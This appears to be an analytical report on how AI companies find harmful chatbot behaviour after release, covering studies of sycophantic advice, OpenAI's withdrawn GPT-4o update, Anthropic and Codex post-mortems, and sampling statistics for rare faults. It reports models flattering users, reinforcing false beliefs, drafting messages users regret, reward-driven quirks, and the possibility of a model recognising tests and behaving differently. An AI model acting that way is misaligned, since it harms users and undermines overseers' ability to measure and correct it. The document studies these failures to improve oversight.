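Similar cases in the random sample from December 2025 suggest why. In the action cases, people had typically sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude drafted. Many regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". In the reality cases, people had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories or other false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still held these beliefs, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down and may well have been grateful.

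The fall in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The result for value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers couldn't find any real examples to check that grader against, and it detected no cases in the random sample of 1.5 million. The result for reality distortion isn't circular in this way, since a user could show signs of acting on a false belief without expressing any opinion of the advice.

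Companies may also train models on user ratings. If users reward flattery, this training can produce more of it, and OpenAI suspected this had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used in training to score responses by how much people are expected to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the average answer. The bias in thumbs-up ratings had apparently not carried over strongly to the preference model, but the model wasn't correcting the problem either. The grader in this test was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

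### Experiments with flattering advice

The Claude ratings come from people who chose their own topics and whether to respond. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning 2,405 people in the United States to receive sycophantic or critical advice about a personal conflict.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four posts in which forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a response that agreed with either the writer or the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

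Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher for quality, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, by 0.61 points. But they felt about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Among the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

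In one of the experiments, some participants were also told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although the text was the same. People rated the supposedly human advice higher, by 0.64 points for quality, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict no more than the advice labelled as AI. This is a good reason not to treat a rating as a measure of benefit or harm.

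In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". They mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had received critical advice. Many users were failing at the first step of the reporting chain because they mistook agreement for an impartial opinion.

The size of the preference is harder to interpret. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would presumably prefer the first, but that doesn't show they would prefer it to tactful, balanced advice. The researchers didn't include a neutral version for comparison, partly because people often read neutral responses as agreement. Nobody outside the real conflicts judged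 who was right, either, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right.

A company can measure sycophancy directly instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then created training examples from the situations where Claude was most prone to sycophancy. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

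### Perhaps users want to defer

The users may be right and the graders wrong. People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and someone who asks an AI to write a difficult message may just want it written. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself and that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their grading scheme can't settle the question, because it counts regularly handing over significant decisions as moderate potential for action distortion, whether the user thought carefully about doing so or drifted into it.

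This defence is fairly plausible for drafted messages, because the user can read the draft and knows who wrote it. It is much less plausible for false beliefs. A person who asks whether their neighbour is spying on them presumably wants the truth, and if they give a thumbs-up to a false "yes", they don't know it is false. The same goes for people who want an impartial view of an argument and mistake flattery for one, although some of Cheng and colleagues' participants may have been happy with comfort.

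Ratings also leave out the interests of people other than the user. A user's partner who doesn't get an apology, or who receives a message written by Claude, can't rate the response.

The evidence on whether people benefit from this kind of use is thin. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI that found no lasting benefit to well-being, but the trials weren't designed to isolate the effect of deference. They also found that mental health conversations made up a larger share of rated conversations in months when more rated conversations were disempowering (a correlation of 0.92), while software development conversations made up a smaller share (−0.92). We can conclude little from either correlation, because two things that both rise over a year will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

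A better test would collect a second rating some days later, after showing people a more balanced answer to the same question. If users still preferred the original, that would be strong evidence that they wanted it. Cheng and colleagues told live-chat participants that the chatbot's stance was assigned as part of the experiment, but only after collecting the ratings, so their results don't show how many would have changed their minds.

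### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations in the random sample, and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because the graders saw one conversation at a time, and someone who regrets a message or has adopted a false belief may not show it in that conversation.

False alarms could also make the figures too high. The 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations, which the grader picked out from some 13,000 that had already shown moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Wrongly flagging 2% of those 13,000 would produce all 270. For reality distortion, the equivalent error rate is about 10%. The researchers argue that a grader prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. That is reasonable, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples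 to check the grader against.

Even a correctly graded transcript doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. If a user sends Claude's draft and then writes "I regretted it instantly", the draft probably harmed them. But they might have sent something worse on their own, or a friend might have given them the same advice.

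## Why did companies miss failures that users were already meeting?

Besides collecting user reports, companies usually run the model on fixed sets of test prompts (offline tests) and have staff try it before a change reaches everyone. Many also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. In each of the three cases below, a fault got past the company's checks, users ran into it, and the company later published an account of what went wrong (a post-mortem).

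### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's responses, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

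The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. Some of the staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged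 sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users complained at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

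That version, from late March, was flattering too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But the March version had also improved at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Some earlier warning signs had looked like praise. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

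### What an A/B test can miss

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, so an A/B test can reliably show that a change made people like the responses more, but not that the change was good for them. OpenAI's small-scale tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. As the Claude ratings showed, people can approve of responses that harm them. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so an A/B test that counted those clicks was not an independent check on the training.

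Measures of use have a similar weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbot characters already in public use, describes A/B testing every model update and judging success mainly by the percentage increase in two measures of engagement. A person who comes to depend on a chatbot will raise both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned to ChatGPT for many hours every day while their mental health collapsed. In a test that measures return visits, their visits would have counted in favour of the new version.

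Even when harmed users do leave, an average can hide them. Suppose a new version makes 99% of users one percentage point more likely to return the next day, and makes the other 1% of users 20 points less likely to return. The average change is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79 points,

so the test favours the new version. This may also be why HH could win its A/B test and then meet such an angry reception. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If only one user in a thousand disliked the update, that was still half a million people, and they could now compare screenshots.

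The same statement blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Short tests are normal in the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that tests typically last between three days and three months. One survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. But on social media, a change in how posts are ranked can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

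Occasionally, the effect changes direction over time. Facebook switched off some of its rules against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

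Such reversals are rare. A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the two-week decision would have matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. But the experts said reversals were more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to signals of content quality. The paper suggests that chatbots may pose a similar problem. Flattery seems a plausible cause of such reversals, since it is pleasant at first but might become tiresome.

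Some evidence points against that, however. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. A longer test that still counted return visits might have favoured HH even more strongly. Most of all, OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy itself. It could have had one before any user saw the update, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

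### Three bugs with different symptoms

The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 came from the systems that run its models. One was a routing error that had been sending some requests to the wrong kind of server for three weeks when two more bugs appeared.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Worse responses | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
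| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

The third bug was older, but a workaround from December 2024 had happened to hide it. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

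Users' chances of meeting the failure depended on where they used Claude. Misrouted requests peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 traffic in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, but at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and below 0.0004% on Google's. Sticky routing widened the differences between users, so one developer could see broken code while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic normally checks a change with standard benchmarks, safety and performance tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small "canary" group. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code, sees the error message and corrects the line, it still passes a test that only checks whether the finished program works, even though the user has a slower and more irritating session.

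Users began reporting worse responses in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped. Engineers did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. Privacy controls slowed them further by limiting when they could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

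### How complaints get diluted

Simple arithmetic shows why the early reports were so hard to interpret. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal responses and 5% of faulty ones. (Both rates are invented.) When the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the overall complaint rate is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%.

With a million responses a day, complaints rise from 10,000 to 10,320. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100, so an extra 320 would stand out if nothing else affected the count. But complaints also vary with the day of the week, the news and the company's other recent releases. If these influences routinely move the count by 5%, or 500 complaints, the increase can't be distinguished from normal variation. More traffic won't help, because the swings grow along with it. If the fault affected 16% of traffic, the complaint rate would be 1.64%, an increase of almost two-thirds,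 which would be easy to notice.

Splitting the complaints by server type and product can reveal the problem at the 0.8% stage, because all the faults in this example occur on one type of server and in one product that makes up a tenth of the traffic.

| Responses counted | Number | Share faulty | Expected complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the fault | 1,000,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 1.000% |
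| All, with the fault | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10,320 | 1.032% |
| The affected product | 100,000 | 8% | 1,320 | 1.32% |
| Requests on the wrong servers | 8,000 | 100% | 400 | 5% |

Each slice's complaint rate is 1% plus four percentage points times the share of its responses that are faulty. Splitting the complaints therefore helps engineers find the fault only if it is more common in some slices than in others. If the fault affected every country equally, each country's complaint rate would be 1.032%. Engineers also need a record of which server produced each response. Anthropic knew that complaints were rising online, but it had no clear way to connect them to each of its recent changes.

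Splitting complaints into many slices produces false leads. If a service has 100 healthy groups of servers, each expecting 100 complaints, the group with the most will typically get about 125 by chance. Engineers can rule out most false leads by checking whether the excess persists the next day.

OpenAI's Codex team used this approach in October 2025, after weeks of public complaints about its coding tool. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. The team upgraded the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. It also tested each type of hardware and modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex from hour to hour varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other features. Some older machines performed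 slightly worse, and the team removed them.

The investigation also found that a bug sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At the complaint rates in the example, a bug that rare would raise the overall rate from 1.000% to at most 1.010%.

Engineers can also split responses this way, without waiting for complaints. When OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, it found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it. That pointed to the personality's training, where OpenAI found a reward signal that favoured creature words.

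### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default setting |
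| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Word limits in the standing instructions | April 16 to 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

At least one of the changes was in effect on all but about five days between March 4 and April 20. A user who never left a session idle would have seen the tool improve on April 7, while another was still complaining on April 10. Together, the reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

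Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At the higher setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Internal tests showed that the medium setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, defended the medium setting as a "sweet spot" for "most users". The tests had therefore detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged what users would accept.

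People with hard problems had more to lose than the average suggests. Anthropic added notices to show users that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. Users told the company that they would rather have the more capable setting by default and choose the faster one for simple tasks, so keeping the default did not mean they approved of it.

The second change was meant to save money and time when someone resumed an old session. The program should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn. As Claude kept working, it had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also used up people's usage allowances faster, which led to other complaints that seemed unrelated.

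This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff were using a different version from the public one. An experiment inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public versions.

Anthropic called sessions left idle for over an hour a "corner case", but for some people they were routine. The programmer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open while writing *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, and had recently closed dozens more. Willison estimated spending more time in these old sessions than in new ones.

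The third change was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, unless a task needed more detail, no more than 100 in a final response. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see the effect of each, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits immediately.

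Outsiders found a larger decline, or none, depending on what they measured. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. But Veracode was comparing models, so its result is weak evidence about whether Claude Code had got worse in March.

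Nolan also reports that Anthropic's early responses implied that users were largely to blame, though the company rejects the charge that it was not open with users. One developer said the experience made people question the quality of their own work. Users who doubt their own work may never report a problem they have noticed.

### How reports helped

Anthropic credits users with helping to expose the faults in both of its post-mortems. In 2026 it said that people who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

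When a user submits a conversation with such a report, engineers can read something that privacy rules might otherwise keep from them. A good example also shows them where to look. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, describes a fault in a security step that ran whenever the tool started. The fault first shipped in version 0.43.0 on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's investigation that month missed it, despite testing versions from 0.40 onwards, which included releases from before and after the fault appeared. In January 2026, the user posted the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect. By the user's account, OpenAI had a fix the next day.

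Users can correctly notice a problem but misidentify its cause. One Claude Code user analysed stored session logs and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February. Cherny replied that a display change had stopped the program from storing the reasoning in those logs, which had probably affected the analysis. The complaint still deserved attention, since Anthropic later confirmed faults from March onwards.

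How quickly user reports led to a fix depended partly on how many people had the same problem. Everyone who used GPT-4o got the flattering version, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The routing error, which at first affected less than 1% of responses, lasted 30 days. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, but Anthropic knew about that change from the start and took time to reverse its decision.

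These cases probably make user reports look more effective than they are, because companies write post-mortems about faults that somebody exposed. Even in these cases, users did not directly identify every cause. Their complaints started the 2026 investigation, but only the line-by-line tests revealed the harm from the word limits.

### Would the remedies have caught these faults?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch the same fault if it recurs, as long as the model doesn't recognise the tests and behave differently, but they would not reveal a habit that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1, released about six months later, brought both calculator hacking and a rise in mentions of goblins.

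OpenAI also made a more general promise to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was staff impressions and the A/B results were good. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April 2025. The promise may be hard to keep, because there is no agreed threshold for when an impression should stop a release, while the drawbacks of a delay are easy to see. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

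OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they can't do by clicking a rating, but they may like the product more than most users do. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, would help much more with flattery that users come to regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy. Finally, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates. Users who know that the model has changed are less likely to blame themselves for a worse answer, although some will start to see faults that aren't there.

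After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a simple check for unexpected characters, which directly addressed the stray Thai text.

Dilution also affects continuous tests. If a test scores 90% on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones, sending 0.8% of the test prompts to the wrong servers lowers the average by only 0.16 percentage points. Engineers would need to test each type of server separately, as the Codex team did.

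The events of 2026 partly tested these remedies, and the results were poor. Anthropic again had trouble telling early reports from normal variation, and its tests again failed to reproduce the faults at first. But the earlier remedies were mainly for the servers that run the models, while the new faults were in Claude Code and related products. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

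Anthropic's second set of remedies fits those faults more closely. It will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. Engineers found the 3% drop once they ran such tests. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. In a retrospective check, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning when the model was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but a check on one known bug doesn't show how many others the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

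More of Anthropic's staff will also use the exact public version of Claude Code. The Codex team went further and moved every OpenAI employee to the public setup during its investigation. This exposes faults that internal software hides, but employees may still use the product differently from customers. If few of them return to day-old sessions, they will rarely encounter a bug that affects only those sessions.

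For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also use gradual releases and "soak periods", in which it watches for problems before going further. This limits how many people are harmed, but it can make complaints harder to interpret. If 1% of users get a version in which every response is faulty, the overall complaint rate in the earlier example rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%.

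Engineers therefore have to compare users who have the change with similar users who don't. *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) describes how Google's system for checking new software does this. The system tests whether the part of the service with the change is meaningfully worse than a control group, not whether the whole service is healthy. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the comparison should catch bad releases without holding up good ones. For a chatbot, that requires better measures than crashes, delays and thumbs-up clicks.

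## How many responses must be checked to find or rule out a rare behaviour?

A company can read a random sample of its production traffic instead of waiting for complaints. The sample size it needs depends on how rare the behaviour is and what the company wants to know. For now, we assume that a reader labels every sampled response correctly.

### When the sample contains no cases

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of responses, *n* random responses are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean sample can't show that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

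(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero. With 95% confidence, 300 clean responses rule out rates above 1 in 100, and about 300,000 rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6.

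The same arithmetic gives the chance of finding an example. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 responses has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 100,000 has a 63% chance. ChatGPT produces enough responses to supply either sample many times over. Labelling them is harder, since a person who spent one minute on each of 300,000 responses would need 5,000 hours.

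Safety tests are usually much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that produces no harmful answer to any of them could still have a harm rate as high as 0.57%, and that bound covers only requests like those in the set. Kaur also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a harm rate from one half as large. When the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. When they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Tests of this size can therefore be nearly useless for rare harms even when they are adequate for common ones.

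The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose one fault never appears in 1,000 responses, so its upper bound is 0.3%, while another appears 30 times in 300,000, a rate of 0.01%. A team that ranked the faults by these figures would put the unseen fault first. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance recommends the rule of three for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, though meant to be cautious, can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions.

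### Intervals for small counts

When a sample does contain some cases, the textbook 95% interval for the rate is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the number of cases, *x*, divided by *n*. This formula treats the count as if it followed a symmetric bell curve. A small count doesn't, because it can't fall below zero but can easily come out at two or three times its expected value. If *x* is zero, the interval has no width at all, as if the sample had proved that the behaviour never occurs.

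The textbook 95% interval can be unreliable even with a large sample. It should contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because the interval from a sample with exactly one case just reaches 0.5% with 591 responses, but falls just short with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one case.

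Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated tests of language models and recommended two kinds of replacement, both available in standard software. The Wilson interval contains every true rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising, and it uses the spread implied by each candidate rate instead of the spread estimated from the sample. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

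[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*x*(1 − *x*/*n*) + *z*²/4)] ÷ (*n* + *z*²).

The other kind is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution for the rate and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys interval, a common choice, is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½, except that its lower limit is zero when *x* is zero. For 100,000 responses, the three methods give these intervals, in cases per 100,000:

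| Method | No cases found | Three cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0 to 0 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 8.0 |

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals differ slightly, but with three cases, the upper limit on the rate is about ten times the lower limit in both. When no cases are found, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.0 because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

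Even the Wilson interval can fail for very rare behaviours. Brown and colleagues showed that its coverage drops to about 84% when the expected number of cases is about 0.18. About one in six such samples contains at least one case, and a single case is enough to push the lower limit above the true rate. An engineer who finds one example of an extremely rare fault is therefore likely to overestimate how common it is.

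### Detecting a change

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate of a fault from 1 to 2 per 100,000. It chooses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the doubling if it is real. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

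which comes to about 2.35 million. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation for comparisons between models.

With 2.35 million responses from each version, the old version should produce about 24 cases and the new one about 47. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 8, so a gap of 23 is usually large enough to detect. Detecting a smaller increase, from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000, takes about 7.8 million responses per version. If the company already knows the old rate precisely from past traffic, it can detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000 with about 1 million responses from the new version alone.

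Giving both versions the same prompts can sometimes further reduce the number of responses needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this pairing reduces noise only if the two models tend to fail on the same questions. If 1 prompt in 50,000 triggers the fault half the time in both versions, and no other prompt ever does, pairing halves the variance of the comparison. Pairing doesn't help if every prompt has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the fault.

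A statistically significant difference may be unrelated to the update. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation. A difference between this month's traffic and last month's could therefore come from a change in users' requests rather than in the model. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model, as in an A/B test, avoids this problem.

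### Looking more than once

Collecting millions of responses takes time, and engineers will want to check the results along the way. If they test at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false alarm is about 19%. It would be 40% with ten separate samples, but is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data. If they kept collecting and testing indefinitely, they would eventually get a significant result even if nothing had changed.

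The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the looks, so each of ten looks uses a threshold of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. Keeping 80% power at the final look then requires about 4 million responses per version instead of 2.35 million. The O'Brien–Fleming method, which is common in medical trials, needs fewer extra responses. It uses much stricter thresholds at the early looks, which allows a threshold of about 3.7% at the last of ten.

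A team can also decide in advance to look only once. Before examining any results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their measurement window at days 7 to 21 after release. A single look suits mild faults, but if a fault could seriously hurt someone, it makes sense to look every day and accept more false alarms.

Tracking many behaviours at once creates a similar problem. With 20 independent behaviours and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team can again divide the 5%, this time among the behaviours, or use one of the less conservative corrections that *evalci* offers.

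### Responses that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the responses are independent. Suppose instead that a team picks 15,000 users at random and reads 20 responses from each, 300,000 in all. If faults cluster by user, the second response from an affected user adds little new information. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of responses per user and *ρ* is the correlation between responses from the same user. A *ρ* of 0 means that a fault in one response reveals nothing about the user's other responses. A *ρ* of 1 means that each user's responses are either all faulty or all fine.

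If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 300,000 responses are equivalent to about 103,000 independent ones. A clean sample would then rule out only rates above roughly 2.9 per 100,000, instead of 1 per 100,000. If *ρ* is 1, the team has in effect checked 15,000 users once each and can rule out only faults that affect more than 1 user in 5,000. The team has to assume a value for *ρ*, because a clean sample contains no cases that could show whether they cluster.

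Drawing individual responses at random from all traffic largely avoids clustering, since 300,000 draws from a service with 700 million users will rarely include the same person twice. Clustering matters more when a team samples whole conversations, studies a small product, or uses a fixed set of test questions. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, a design effect of about 9, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

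Many published error bars are probably too narrow, partly for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

### OpenAI's threshold for a new misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues planned to search about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour, and had to decide how common a type must be for them to expect the search to find it. They assumed that the search would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new types. They preregistered these assumptions, meaning that they recorded them before seeing the results.

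They allowed a 5% chance that any sufficiently common type would occur fewer than 10 times. Shared among 10 types, that leaves 0.5% for each. If a type is expected to occur *λ* times in the sample, the condition is

P(fewer than 10 cases) = Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*ᵏ/*k*! = 0.005, summed from *k* = 0 to 9.

The solution is *λ* ≈ 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The expected count has to be twice the required 10 because the actual count varies by chance. A type expected to occur 10 times would occur fewer than 10 times in about 46% of samples.

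The seemingly arbitrary limit of 10 new types has little effect on the result. Raising it to 100 would increase the threshold only from about 2.9 to 3.4 per 100,000. The result depends far more on the assumption that the search never misses a type with 10 cases.

Suppose the search detects each case with probability *s*, independently of the others, and needs to detect only one. It will completely miss a type at the threshold with probability e^(−20*s*), which is about 2% if *s* is 20% and 37% if *s* is 5%. With *s* at 5%, a type would have to occur in about 15 of every 100,000 conversations before the chance of missing it fell to 0.5%. The assumption of independence may also be too optimistic. If the model doing the search classifies a certain behaviour as normal, it could miss all 20 cases, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

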